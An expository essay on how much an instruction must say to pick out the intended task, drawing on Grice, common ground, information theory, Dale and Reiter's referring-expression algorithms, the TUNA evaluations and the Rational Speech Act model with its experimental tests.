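# How much a human must say for an instruction to pick out the intended task

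## What a listener needs in order to know which task is meant

An instruction usually describes only part of the task. The listener supplies the rest from what is in view, from habit, and from what the speaker and listener know about each other. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have studied this mostly through the narrower problem of how a speaker gets a listener to pick out one object among several. Here, "speaker" means whoever gives the instruction and "listener" means whoever must act on it, whether human or machine.

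If there are several cups on the table, the instruction "put the cup away" doesn't specify which one is meant. It also doesn't specify where the cup should go, whether to move it now or after the guests have left, or whether to wash it first. An instruction is underspecified when its words alone fit more than one task, and nearly every instruction people give is underspecified. Most of the time nobody notices, because the listener sees one dirty cup by the sink and deals with it.

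### One thing among several

In *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, Dale and Reiter (1994) study how programs can describe objects. They call the things the listener is currently attending to the context set, and every member except the intended one a distractor. A distinguishing description is true of the intended thing and of no distractor. In their example, the speaker means a small black dog, and the distractors are a large white dog and a small black cat. "The black dog" works because "black" rules out the other dog and "dog" rules out the cat. "The small dog" also works. "The small black one" fails, despite having more adjectives, because the cat is also small and black.

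They add that the listener must know, or easily see, that the description fits. If a bus passenger asks a stranger where to get off and hears "Get off one stop before I do", the description is true of exactly one stop, but the passenger can't use it without knowing where the stranger will get off.

These definitions carry over from objects to tasks. For "put the cup away", the context set is everything the listener thinks the speaker might want done, and the instruction has to separate one of those things from the others. (Choosing among several descriptions that would all do is a further problem, and a hard one to compute if the program must find the shortest.)

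Whether a description picks out one thing depends on what else is around. The psychologist David Olson built an account of meaning on this in 1970. Clark and Bangerter, in *Changing Ideas about Reference*, retell it with a set of drawn figures, of which the speaker wants the small circle. If one of the other figures is a circle and another is small, "the circle" and "the small figure" are both ambiguous, so the speaker has to say "the small circle". Without the other circle, "the circle" is enough, though the intended figure has not changed. Speakers adjusted in this way in an experiment that Clark and Bangerter describe. People who had to pick out a shoe from a set with two other shoes called it, for example, "the dress shoe", while people who saw the same shoe among things that were not shoes called it "the shoe".

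Looking back on his paper in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Olson (1983) added that people see a block as round or as white depending on what is next to it, while a word sets its object against the alternatives that a whole language community has traditionally marked out. The words of an instruction therefore rule out some tasks regardless of the setting. For any English speaker, "put away" excludes "throw away" in any kitchen.

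Clark and Bangerter think the 1970 account leaves out too much, and their first objection is that it ignores the listener. It treats referring as something a speaker does alone and in one step, regardless of who is listening or what the two have said to each other before. It also assumes a definite set of alternatives, which they reject too.

### What the listener may assume

*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975), drawn from lectures the philosopher Paul Grice gave in 1967, treats talk as a cooperative effort in which each side expects the other to follow certain maxims. Two of them concern quantity. The first asks speakers to give as much information as the conversation needs at that point, and the second is "Do not make your contribution more informative than is required". Grice compares this with mending a car, where someone who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four,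 rather than two or six. He framed the maxims for exchanges of information and said they would need broadening to cover directing other people's actions, as instructions do.

Grice was unsure about his second maxim of quantity, which tells speakers not to give more information than is needed. Saying too much might only waste time, but it can also raise side issues or make the listener look for a point that isn't there. Dale and Reiter give an example of the latter. In a room with one table, "Sit by the brown wooden table" gets the listener to the right place just as "Sit by the table" does, but she may wonder why the colour and the wood matter.

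Her conclusion is an implicature, something that listeners take a speaker to convey without saying it and can work out by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. In the table case the implicature is false, because the speaker meant nothing by the extra words, but implicatures usually help. Grice imagines a driver who has run out of petrol and a passer-by who tells him there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has not said that the garage is open, but his remark would be irrelevant unless he thought it might be. A listener can use the same reasoning to work out which cup is meant in "put the cup away". If one cup is empty and the other is half full of hot tea, a cooperative speaker who said only "the cup" must have thought the choice was obvious, and it is obvious only if she meant the empty one.

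According to Grice, a listener works out an implicature from the meaning of the words, the maxims, the context and background knowledge. Both speaker and listener must have all of this available, and both must know or assume that they do. That last requirement is common ground, which Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, defines as everything the members of a group take themselves to share, whether they know, believe, perceive or only assume it. Two people can have the same information without it being common ground, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) shows. Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends the same message separately to Barney. Both men then know about the visit, but neither knows that the other does. If she had written to them jointly, the visit would be common ground, and Fred could have said "let's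 take her to lunch" to Barney without explaining who or when.

Clark distinguishes personal from communal common ground. Personal common ground comes from experiences that particular people have shared, such as the conversation in which two flatmates decided to keep cups above the sink. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same community, and includes the practice of washing a cup before shelving it. A new cleaner shares only the communal kind with the flatmates, so they will have to tell him where the cups go.

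By Clark's account, chatbots are worse off than the cleaner. They have no biography, which limits the personal common ground they can build, and the only community they share with an English-speaking user is that of English speakers. A nuclear physicist will wonder whether she can talk about leptons to a chatbot as she would to a colleague. Today's systems plainly know about leptons, but she has no sign that the chatbot belongs to her field, so she cannot tell in advance what she may leave out.

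Common ground can help a listener work out what a speaker means even when the description fails Olson's test. Clark and two colleagues had a student stop people on the Stanford campus, hand them a photograph of a garden with four types of flower, and ask, "How would you describe the colour of this flower?" On Olson's account, nobody should be able to answer. But when one flower stood out a little, 55 per cent of people described it straight away, and the others asked which one he meant. When no flower stood out, only 15 per cent described one.

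A second photograph showed Ronald Reagan, then president, next to his budget director, David Stockman, with neither man more prominent. When the student asked, "You know who this man is, don't you?", 80 per cent of people answered Reagan and nobody answered Stockman. When the student asked other people whether they had any idea at all who this man was, 20 per cent answered Stockman and nobody answered Reagan. Everyone else in both groups asked for clarification. The picture was the same, so the difference must come from how familiar the student seemed to assume the man was.

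So a description can succeed without being a distinguishing one. Context makes some candidates more likely than others, but nearly half the people with the helpful flower photograph still asked, which suggests that context seldom settles which candidate is meant the way a distinguishing description does.

### Which omissions can go wrong

A listener needs to fill in a missing detail correctly only if the speaker cares about it. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, distinguish pragmatic underspecification, where the speaker has a preference and leaves the listener to work it out, from indifferent underspecification, where any choice is acceptable. They call a single missing detail an inferred omission in the first case and an indifferent omission in the second. Suppose the speaker wants the cup on the high shelf, out of a toddler's reach, but does not say so. The choice of shelf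 is an inferred omission, and a listener who uses the low shelf has failed. If the speaker does not mind which way the handle points, its direction is an indifferent omission, and the listener can point it any way.

Both kinds of omission sound the same, so the listener has to guess which kind it is before guessing what to do. The speaker cannot always help. Wagner and colleagues count latent preferences, which people discover only after they see the result, as inferred omissions. A speaker may sincerely say that any shelf will do and change her mind when she opens the cupboard. Wagner and colleagues also include delegation. A manager who says "handle the deployment" has not formed a view on the details and trusts the engineer to choose well. Some of the engineer's possible choices would still be bad, though delegation is easy to mistake for indifference.

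### Counting what must be said

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, set meaning aside and treated a message as one selected from a set of possible messages. If there are N equally likely messages, the natural measure of the information in choosing one is the logarithm of N. With base 2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options.

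Suppose there are four cups on the table, two places where a cup might go, and two times to move it. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 candidate tasks. If the listener finds them all equally likely, the instruction must carry log₂ 16 = 4 bits, with two for the cup, one for the place and one for the time. Four yes-or-no answers would identify the task, each halving the list.

Candidates are rarely equally likely, as the flowers showed. The probability the listener gives each one before hearing the instruction is the prior. The lecture notes *ORIE 4742* state the general rule, which is that an outcome of probability p has an information content of log₂(1/p) bits. This quantity, also written −log₂ p, is the outcome's surprisal. For an instruction it becomes

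bits needed = −log₂ P(intended task | context)

With sixteen equally likely tasks, the intended one has a probability of 1/16, and the instruction must supply 4 bits, as before. Now suppose one cup is dirty and stands by the sink, so the listener already gives the intended task a probability of 0.5. The instruction then needs to supply only 1 bit. If the listener were certain, the speaker would only need to say "go ahead".

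A speaker who wants something unusual must give more information than they would to a listener with no expectations. In the same kitchen, the other fifteen tasks share the remaining half of the probability. If they are equally likely, each has a probability of 1/30, and asking for one takes log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, instead of 4. Context still shortens requests on average, because half need 1 bit and half need 4.9, so the average is a little under 3 bits.

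Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, base a broader argument on the general form of this result. Whenever context is informative about meaning, knowing the context lowers the average uncertainty about what is meant. An efficient language therefore leaves out what the context already supplies, and its sentences look ambiguous out of context. On this view, "put the cup away" is both short and vague on paper because it omits what the listener can get from context.

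The number of bits a word carries, though, depends on what the listener is choosing between. "Blue" carries two bits if the four cups have four different colours and each is equally likely to be the one meant, and none if they are all blue. Olson made the same point without numbers. The formula also assumes that the speaker and listener have agreed on an ideal code beforehand. English is not an ideal code for four particular cups, so real instructions run longer than the minimum.

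The measure makes two larger assumptions, that speaker and listener have the same prior and that they agree on the list of candidates. Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument requires both parties to have the same or very similar probabilistic models. *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding* (Braverman and Juba, 2018) analyzes the case where their probabilities for any given message differ by at most a factor α, and the speaker knows α but not the listener's prior. In the worst case, ignoring smaller terms, communication without errors then takes 2 log₂ α bits more than it would with a shared prior. For α = 16, that is 8 extra bits. The 2 arises because the listener may underrate the intended message by a factor α and also overrate a rival by the same factor. To be safe, the speaker has to rule out even rivals that she considers almost α² times less likely than what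 she means.

If the speaker accepts a misunderstanding rate of one in four, the 8 extra bits fall to about 6. The number falls further if the listener can reply to tell the speaker when to stop. It is then roughly the relative entropy of the two priors, which measures how far apart they are and here can never exceed log₂ α, or 4 bits. All this matters when the list of tasks is long, but not much in the kitchen, where the speaker could ignore the prior and name one of the sixteen tasks in 4 bits.

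The extra information needed is harder to calculate when the speaker and listener disagree about which tasks are on the list. Clark and Bangerter count the fixed set of alternatives among Olson's mistakes, and the problem is easy to see with tasks. The sixteen candidates came from deciding in advance that only the cup, the place and the time were in question. A listener who also wonders whether to wash the cup has thirty-two candidates, and needs a fifth bit if both answers are equally likely. If the intended task is missing from the listener's list, its probability is zero and the formula has no finite value. The speaker must then first get the listener to see that such a task is possible.

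## The shortest sufficient description: Dale and Reiter's algorithms

When speaker and listener agree on the candidates, the speaker can choose her words by elimination. Each property she mentions rules out some of the distractors (the candidates she doesn't mean), and she has said enough once none are left. In the 1980s and 1990s computer scientists wrote programs that do this, because software that writes recipes or help texts has to refer to particular things. They call the task referring-expression generation.

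Dale and Reiter describe each object by attributes and their values, such as "colour: black", and call each such pair a property. A distinguishing description is then a set of properties that meets two conditions:

- C1: every property in the description is true of the intended object.
- C2: for every distractor, at least one property in the description is false.

"The black dog" meets both in the earlier example, because "dog" rules out the cat and "black" rules out the other dog. Mathematicians call this problem set cover: given a list of items and a collection of sets, choose sets until every item is in at least one of them. Here the items are the distractors, and each property corresponds to the set of distractors it rules out.

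A third condition, C3, is their requirement that the listener know or easily see that the description fits. "Get off one stop before I do" fails it. So does asking for the magenta plug if the listener can't tell magenta from maroon, or identifying a component by its manufacturer if she would have to take it apart to find out. A program can check C1 and C2 from a table of objects, but it needs some model of the listener to check C3. Dale and Reiter's own algorithm includes a function for this. When they installed the algorithm in IDAS, a system that writes documentation for complex electronic machinery, the function returned "true" for every accurate property, so in practice they assumed that C3 held.

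### What brevity costs

Krahmer and van Deemter point out in *Computational Generation of Referring Expressions* that a program that only had to identify an object could list everything it knew about the object. This list would identify the object whenever any description would. But listeners may read something into the extra words, as with the brown wooden table.

Reiter's *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Conversational Implicatures* gives examples where the false implicature could do more harm. Suppose the only trees nearby are a pine and an oak. A listener told "Wait for me by the 50-foot-high pine" may conclude that there is another pine in the area with a different height, and she might go looking for it. "The tree that has pinecones" suggests that the tree isn't a pine, since the speaker could have just said "the pine".

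The most literal way to follow Grice's maxims is always to give the description with the fewest properties, which Dale and Reiter call Full Brevity. A program can find it by testing each property on its own, then every pair, then every group of three, and stopping at the first success. If the object has n properties and the shortest description needs k of them, the number of descriptions to check is

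C(n, 1) + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, k)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i properties out of n. For 3 properties out of 10 this is 10 + 45 + 120 = 175. For 4 out of 20 it is more than 6,000, and for 5 out of 50 it is over 2,000,000.

Reiter showed that finding the shortest description is the same problem as finding the smallest set cover, which is NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size), and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Reiter suspected that people are not very good at NP-hard problems either, and concluded that the conventions of language probably don't require anyone to solve them.

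Counting words instead of properties doesn't make the shortest description easier to find. Suppose a child has a pumpkin in one hand and a slice of pumpkin pie in the other. "The child holding a slice of pumpkin pie" is longer than necessary, since "the child holding a pumpkin" also picks the child out. But deleting only "slice" leaves nonsense. A program has to delete "slice", "of" and "pie" together to find the shorter phrase, and in general it may have to try every subset of the words.

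### Three cheaper methods

Dale and Reiter compare Full Brevity with three methods that run in polynomial time. In their example of how such a method can miss the shortest description, the speaker means the first of seven cups.

| Cup | Size | Colour | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (intended) | large | red | plastic |
| 2 | small | red | plastic |
| 3 | small | red | paper |
| 4 | medium | red | paper |
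| 5 | large | green | paper |
| 6 | large | blue | paper |
| 7 | large | blue | plastic |

"Large" rules out cups 2, 3 and 4, and "red" rules out cups 5, 6 and 7. Together they rule out all six distractors, so "the large red cup" is enough. No other pair of properties rules out all six.

The Greedy Heuristic repeatedly adds whichever property rules out the most remaining distractors. It comes from Dale's *Cooking Up Referring Expressions*, which used it in EPICURE, a program that writes recipes. Dale gave each property a score for discriminatory power. If there are N objects and the property is true of n of them, including the intended one, the score is (N − n)/(N − 1). It is 1 for a property that singles out the object and 0 for one that every object shares. Three of the seven cups are plastic, so "plastic" scores 4/6. "Large" and "red" are each true of four cups and score 3/6. The Greedy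 Heuristic therefore starts with "plastic", which leaves cups 2 and 7 to rule out. Only "large" rules out cup 2 and only "red" rules out cup 7, so it adds both and produces "the large red plastic cup". Dale had presented the method as a way to find the shortest description, but Reiter pointed out that it sometimes produces a longer one.

Reiter's own proposal, Local Brevity, starts from a description that already works and shortens it. It drops any unnecessary property, and replaces several properties with a single new one if the result is shorter. It would change "the sleeping female dog" to "the small dog" if both picked out the same animal. It also chooses ordinary words over specialised ones. Given "the large red plastic cup", it drops "plastic" as unnecessary, leaving "the large red cup". It can still miss the shortest description in other cases, because it adds only one new property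 at a time. If the only way to shorten a description of three properties is to swap all three for two different ones, Local Brevity leaves it unchanged.

The Incremental Algorithm, which Dale and Reiter recommend, doesn't look for the most useful property at all. The programmer gives it a fixed list of attributes, called the preference order, with the ones that people most like to use at the top. The program then works as follows:

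1. Take the next attribute on the list.
2. If the object's value for it rules out at least one remaining distractor, add the property and cross off the distractors it rules out. Otherwise skip it.
3. Stop when no distractors remain, and add a noun if the description lacks one.

The algorithm never removes a property once it has added it. With the order colour, size, material, it adds "red", which rules out cups 5, 6 and 7, then "large", which rules out the rest, and it stops at "the large red cup". If material comes first, it adds "plastic", which leaves cups 2 and 7 still to rule out. It then needs both "red" and "large", so it produces "the large red plastic cup". Of the six possible orders, only the two with material last give the shortest description.

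The algorithm also sets how specific each value is. It starts with the everyday word and uses a more specific one only if that rules out more distractors. For a chihuahua, it produces "dog" when the distractor is a cat, and "chihuahua" when the distractor is a poodle, provided the listener can tell the breeds apart.

The Incremental Algorithm is fast because it doesn't compare properties with each other. Its running time is roughly the number of distractors multiplied by the number of properties in the final description. For the Greedy Heuristic and Local Brevity, that figure is multiplied again by the number of properties available. To find a four-property description of an object with 20 properties and 50 distractors, they need about 4,000 steps, while the Incremental Algorithm needs about 200.

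Dale and Reiter also argued that the Incremental Algorithm resembles what people do. In experiments, people often said "the white bird" when there was only one bird in the picture, and they began speaking before they had finished looking at the alternatives. Full Brevity and Local Brevity never produce a redundant adjective. The Greedy Heuristic can, but it has to check all the distractors before it chooses its first property.

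### When extra detail misleads

If people use redundant adjectives all the time, listeners can't be drawing false conclusions from every one of them. Dale and Reiter accepted this and stopped trying to eliminate redundancy, though they said nobody yet knew enough to predict when an unnecessary word would mislead.

In a later paper, *The Role of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, Dale and Reiter argue that the maxims describe how cooperative talk turns out, and that a program needs only to pursue its goals by the means usual in the setting, without following the maxims as rules. People seldom identify a pen by its maker in casual conversation, so "Give me the Staedtler pen" may suggest that the speaker prefers that brand. In a stockroom, where the maker is a normal way to tell pens apart, the listener will probably think the speaker is just identifying the pen.

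Dale and Reiter advise identifying things only by the attributes that people ordinarily use for identification in that setting, which the Incremental Algorithm does if its preference order is good. By this reasoning, "the brown table" should rarely mislead anyone, while "the 50-foot-high pine" still might. Sometimes the speaker wants the listener to draw a conclusion. "Sit by the newly painted table" works as a warning partly because the listener can't usually see that paint is new, so she looks for another reason the speaker mentioned it.

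### How the algorithms compare with people

Dale and Reiter relied on published experiments and did not test whether their algorithm's descriptions matched human ones. About sixteen years later, *Generation of Referring Expressions*, by van Deemter, Gatt and colleagues, tested the algorithm along with Full Brevity and the Greedy Heuristic. They built a collection of human descriptions called the TUNA corpus. Sixty people working online saw sets of pictures in which a red border marked one or two targets among six distractors, and typed descriptions to identify the targets. Some sets showed furniture that varied in colour, size and orientation, and others showed black-and-white photographs of men. The experiment produced 2,280 descriptions.

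The researchers told participants that a program would interpret each description and remove the right picture. In fact, it removed the wrong one on a random quarter of trials, which may have made people more cautious. To check whether this mattered, the researchers also scored the algorithms on descriptions from a later experiment without these errors. For single pieces of furniture, the algorithms' average scores on the two collections correlated at 0.985.

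To compare an algorithm's description with a person's, van Deemter and colleagues used the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × (attributes in both) / (attributes in the person's + attributes in the algorithm's)

If a person says "the large red plastic cup" and the algorithm produces "the large red cup", they share three attributes, counting the noun, out of four and three. The score is 6/7, or about 0.86, and a perfect match scores 1. To keep the comparison fair, every algorithm added a noun. The results for single targets, with a baseline that added properties at random until it had identified the target, were:

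| Method | Furniture: Dice | Furniture: perfect matches | People: Dice | People: perfect matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental, best order tested | 0.917 | 60.9% | 0.844 | 44.7% |
| Full Brevity | 0.841 | 39.1% | 0.764 | 34.1% |
| Greedy Heuristic | 0.829 | 37.2% | 0.693 | 8.3% |
| Random properties | 0.840 | 31.4% | 0.598 | 11.4% |
| Incremental, worst order tested | 0.780 | 18.6% | 0.344 | 0% |

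So the Incremental Algorithm was both the best method and the worst, depending on the preference order. An earlier test on descriptions of drawers in a filing cabinet didn't show this because, as van Deemter and colleagues point out, it pooled all 24 possible orders and counted a description as a success if any one of them produced it. Scored that way, the Incremental Algorithm reproduced 95.1 per cent of the descriptions, against 79.6 per cent for the Greedy Heuristic.

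A good order was easy to find for furniture, because psychologists already knew that people like to mention colour, and the two orders that began with colour did best. There was much less research on beards and glasses, so the researchers counted how often people mentioned each attribute in a separate sample. People mentioned beards, glasses and hair most often, and the researchers tried all six orders of those three. The order glasses, beard, hair matched people's descriptions perfectly 44.7 per cent of the time, while hair, glasses, beard did so only 3.8 per cent of the time, which is worse than choosing at random.

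Krahmer and van Deemter write that nobody knows a procedure for finding a good order for the attributes, and trying every order is seldom practical. The eight attributes used for the photographs can be ordered in 40,320 ways. But ranking the top three (beard, glasses, hair) by how often people mentioned them gave 36.4 per cent perfect matches, slightly more than Full Brevity. A sample of human descriptions therefore seems to help a good deal. Van Deemter and colleagues recommend the Greedy Heuristic, with a noun added, when there is no such evidence about a new kind of object.

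Van Deemter and colleagues also doubt that speed is a strong reason to prefer the Incremental Algorithm. The Greedy Heuristic runs in polynomial time too, and by the usual standards of complexity theory the difference between them is minor. Even Full Brevity becomes polynomial once the length of a description is limited. It can still be slow, since a five-property description can have 2,000,000 candidates, but the theoretical result has little bearing on everyday cases, where a few properties usually suffice. They think it should matter more how closely the output resembles human descriptions, because none of these algorithms is meant to reproduce the steps by which a person arrives at one.

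All the algorithms rule out every distractor if the available properties allow it, but people do not always do so. Chen and van Deemter (2020), in *Lessons from Computational Modelling of Reference Production in Mandarin and English*, re-annotated the English descriptions and found that 37 of 158 descriptions of single pieces of furniture (23 per cent) also fitted a distractor, as did 7 of 132 descriptions of photographs of people. The participants were typing for a program that couldn't ask what they meant, so in conversation people might rule out distractors more often, or might not need to.

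Chen and van Deemter also ran the algorithms on a Mandarin version of the corpus, because some linguists have held that Mandarin speakers leave more to context than English speakers do. Full Brevity with a noun did best on the Mandarin descriptions of people, with 23.2 per cent perfect matches against 16.3 per cent for the best Incremental order. When they looked only at scenes the English participants had also described, the difference between the two methods was no longer statistically significant.

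### Choosing properties to suit the situation

Van Deemter and colleagues prefer algorithms that decide in each situation which attributes to use. Unlike a fixed order, the Greedy Heuristic can take into account that size is nearly useless when 90 per cent of the objects are the same size as the target. But discriminatory power isn't enough either. If only one person in a room has green eyes, "green-eyed" rules out everyone else, but it doesn't help a listener on the far side of the room. The Incremental Algorithm can put eye colour low on its list, but then eye colour stays low even when the listener is close by.

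How far an object stands out on a property also affects which property speakers mention. In a 1976 experiment that van Deemter and colleagues describe, German speakers had to pick out one of two candles. The target was 50 mm wide and 120 mm high, and the other was 25 mm wide and 100 mm high, so the target was twice as wide but only a fifth taller. "Fat" and "tall" each ruled out the other candle and so had equal discriminatory power, but speakers overwhelmingly said "fat".

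Another option is to learn the preferences from examples. Monroe and Potts (2015), in *Learning in the Rational Speech Acts Model*, trained a statistical model of a speaker that takes account of how a listener would interpret each description. In a small demonstration, they trained it on two examples in which people said "person" although everyone in view was a person, then tested it on a case in which only "glasses" would separate the target from the distractor. A model based only on the examples produced "person" but didn't favor mentioning the glasses. A model based only on the listener's interpretation avoided the ambiguity but didn't favor adding "person". The combined model did both, and it reproduced the descriptions in the TUNA corpus better than either approach alone.

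All these tests measure how closely a program's descriptions match those of human speakers, which is a poor guide to whether a listener can find the right thing. Krahmer and van Deemter imagine a scene with a man in a suit on the left, a woman in the middle and another man on the right. A person describes the first man as "the man in the suit next to a woman". Compared with this, "the man in the suit" and "the man next to a woman" get the same Dice score, though the second fits both men. In public competitions based on TUNA, researchers also measured how quickly and accurately people found the target from each program's descriptions. These results had essentially no correlation with the scores for resemblance to human descriptions.

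Modern vision-language models, which work with images as well as text, tend to include unnecessary information in their descriptions and still often fail to single out the target, according to *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026). The paper proposes using the listener's eye movements as a measure, because they show which words help her find the object.

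## How listeners fill in what was left unsaid: a probabilistic model and two tests

Dale and Reiter's algorithms add properties until no distractor is left. Listeners can often identify the target from a shorter description, as some people on the Stanford campus did when one flower stood out a little. They have expectations about what a speaker is likely to mean, and they can consider what she would have said if she had meant something else. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, combined these two considerations in a calculation now known as the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model. The name covers a family of models in which speaker and listener reason about each other using Bayes' rule, which multiplies how likely something was beforehand by how well it explains the evidence. The speaker model that Monroe and Potts trained on the TUNA descriptions belongs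 to this family.

### The model in three steps

The model starts with a literal listener, who uses only the meaning of the words and the prior. If o is an object, u is what the speaker says and P(o) is the prior probability of o, then

L₀(o | u) ∝ P(o) if u is true of o, and 0 if it is not

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The listener calculates the right-hand side for every object, then scales the results so they add up to 1. If he hears "the cup" and sees two equally likely cups, he gives each a probability of 0.5.

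Next comes a speaker who imagines how this listener would take each thing she could say, and weighs that against the effort of saying it:

S(u | o) ∝ exp(α × [ln L₀(o | u) − C(u)])

The term ln L₀(o | u) measures informativeness. It is 0 if the words would make the listener certain of the right object, and it becomes more negative as he becomes less likely to choose it. Apart from the base of the logarithm, this is surprisal with a minus sign, so every bit that the words fail to supply counts against them. C(u) is the cost of the words, which may depend on how long or how rare they are. The number α sets how consistently the speaker chooses the best option. At α = 0 she picks any true word at random, and as α grows she almost always says whatever scores highest. (Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *When redundancy is useful*, give informativeness and cost separate weights, and let a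 word fit an object to some degree instead of being simply true or false, which helps to explain redundant adjectives.)

Finally, a pragmatic listener hears the words and works backwards:

L₁(o | u) ∝ S(u | o) × P(o)

An object is a good guess if the speaker would probably have used those words for it, and if she was likely to mean it in the first place.

The effort needed to say a phrase matters to the listener too. *Reasoning in Reference Games* (Franke and Degen, 2016) gives an example. If Jones complains of a hurt finger, people tend to assume that he doesn't mean his thumb, because "thumb" would have been just as easy to say. If Smith complains of a hurt toe, it could well be the big toe. "Big toe" takes more effort to say than "toe", so the listener can infer less from Smith not saying it.

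### One game worked by hand

Suppose a screen shows a green circle, a green square and a blue circle, and the speaker may use only one word to pick out one of them. She says "green". That rules out the blue circle, and a literal listener who at first considered all three objects equally likely would give each green object a probability of 0.5.

The pragmatic listener considers what else she could have said. Let α be 1 and let every word cost the same. Frank and Goodman also assume that the speaker imagines a literal listener with no favourites, whatever the real listener's prior. The formula for the speaker then becomes very simple. She chooses each true word in proportion to 1 divided by the number of objects it fits. "Green" and "circle" each fit two objects and score 1/2, while "blue" and "square" each fit one and score 1. Scaling the scores for each object gives these probabilities:

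| Object the speaker means | "green" | "circle" | "square" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green circle | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Green square | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The listener who hears "green" compares 1/2 with 1/3. If all three objects were equally likely beforehand, the green circle now has a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6, and the green square has 0.4. The word fits both equally well, but someone who meant the square had a clearer word and would probably have used it.

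The strength of the conclusion depends on α. With α = 4, a speaker who meant the square would say "green" only 1 time in 17, and the green circle's probability rises to 0.89. With α = 0, it drops back to 0.5, because the choice of a speaker who picks her words at random tells the listener nothing more. A word's cost can have the same effect. If "square" were harder to say, with a cost of ln 2 (about 0.69), a speaker with α = 1 who meant the square would say "green" half the time, and the listener would again find the two objects equally likely.

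Now change the prior. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, reprint results from an earlier experiment with objects arranged like these. In it, 240 people guessed which object a speaker meant without knowing what she had said. Twelve per cent chose the green circle, 30 per cent the green square and 58 per cent the blue circle. With these figures as the prior and α back at 1, hearing "green" gives

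- green circle: 0.12 × 1/2 = 0.06
- green square: 0.30 × 1/3 = 0.10

After scaling, the green square has a probability of 0.625 and the green circle 0.375, so the listener now favors the square over the circle after hearing the same word from the same speaker. The listener's choice switches to the square once its prior is more than one and a half times the circle's.

### Frank and Goodman's experiment

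Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people in the United States, each of whom gave one answer. Everyone saw three objects that varied in two features out of colour, shape and texture, and divided a stake of 100 between the possible answers. In some of the seven types of scene, the intended object was the only one with its colour and the only one with its shape, while in others it shared its colour, its shape or both with another object.

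The researchers divided the participants into three groups, one for each part of the calculation. To test the formula for the speaker, 206 people bet on which of two words a speaker would use for a marked object. Another 276 learned only that the speaker had used a word they didn't know, and bet on which object she meant. Their bets supplied the prior, which Frank and Goodman equated with salience, or how much an object stands out visually or because of what people have been talking about. They knew of no way to calculate it in advance. The remaining 263 people heard the word, such as "blue", and bet on which object she meant.

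Frank and Goodman set α to 1 and gave every word the same cost, so they had no parameters left to fit to the data. The model's predictions correlated with the speakers' bets at 0.98. The prior alone correlated with the listeners' bets at only 0.19, but combining it with the formula for the speaker raised the correlation to 0.99. Some of these predictions were easy, because when a word fits only one object, listeners should bet everything on that object. Without the predictions of 0 and 100, the correlation was 0.87.

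### How far listeners reason

Sikos and colleagues re-examined the scenes and found that few of them could show whether listeners think about what else the speaker might have said. In about a third, the word fitted only one object. In about 40 per cent, the word was ambiguous and reasoning about the speaker could not resolve it. Only about 17 per cent were like the game with the green circle, where such reasoning favours a single object. Any model that includes the meanings of the words and how much each object stands out should do well on the rest.

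They therefore compared the RSA model with a literal listener that used the measured prior, a comparison the original experiment lacked. Their first experiment used coloured boots, mitts, fish and tables, and they analysed 3,374 people's answers. The RSA model's predictions correlated with listeners' choices at 0.87, compared with the 0.99 that Frank and Goodman had found, and the literal listener's did slightly better, at 0.89. Excluding predictions of 0 and 100, the correlations were 0.52 for the RSA model and 0.61 for the literal listener. In the scenes that mattered most, people seemed to be guessing. When the scene showed a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot, 49 per cent of those who heard "blue" chose the blue boot, as did 46 per cent of those who heard "boot".

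The speakers' word choices gave listeners further evidence about the target. When the target was the blue mitt, 94 per cent of speakers said "mitt" and 6 per cent said "blue". When it was the blue boot, 32 per cent said "blue". A listener who knew these rates and had no prior preference among the objects should choose the blue boot about 84 per cent of the time on hearing "blue".

Other scenes contained two identical blue boots and a blue mitt. If the speaker says "blue", the model lowers the probability of the mitt, because she could have said "mitt". Yet 79 per cent of listeners chose it. The mitt stood out, and 69 per cent of people had picked it without knowing which word the speaker had used. With that prior, the RSA formula gives the mitt a probability of about 0.58. The mitt is still the favourite, but only because the prior outweighs the reasoning about the speaker. The literal listener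 gives it 0.69, which is closer to the observed 79 per cent.

Sikos and colleagues did find some reasoning about the speaker in two further experiments, the second of which asked people to help a bomb squad officer save a city. When the scene contained a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot, 64 per cent of those who heard "blue" chose the blue boot in the first of these experiments, and 61 per cent did in the second. Only 45 and 37 per cent of those who heard "boot" chose it. The earlier experiment with circles and squares had a similar split. Of those who heard the colour word, 64 per cent chose the green circle, although the prior favoured the square. Of those who heard "circle", 65 per cent chose the blue circle, which stood out most. Neither model explains why colour words should prompt this reasoning and shape words should not.

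People may have little reason to think hard about a single guess involving a cartoon boot. Franke and Degen instead had each participant play 66 rounds with pictures of monsters and robots in hats or scarves, and analysed the answers of 51 people. The sender could use only four pictures as messages, and there was none for "robot" or "scarf". In the easier rounds, the message might be a red hat when both a robot and a green monster wore one. A sender who meant the green monster could have used its own picture, so the hat probably meant the robot. People chose the robot or its equivalent in 77 per cent of these rounds.

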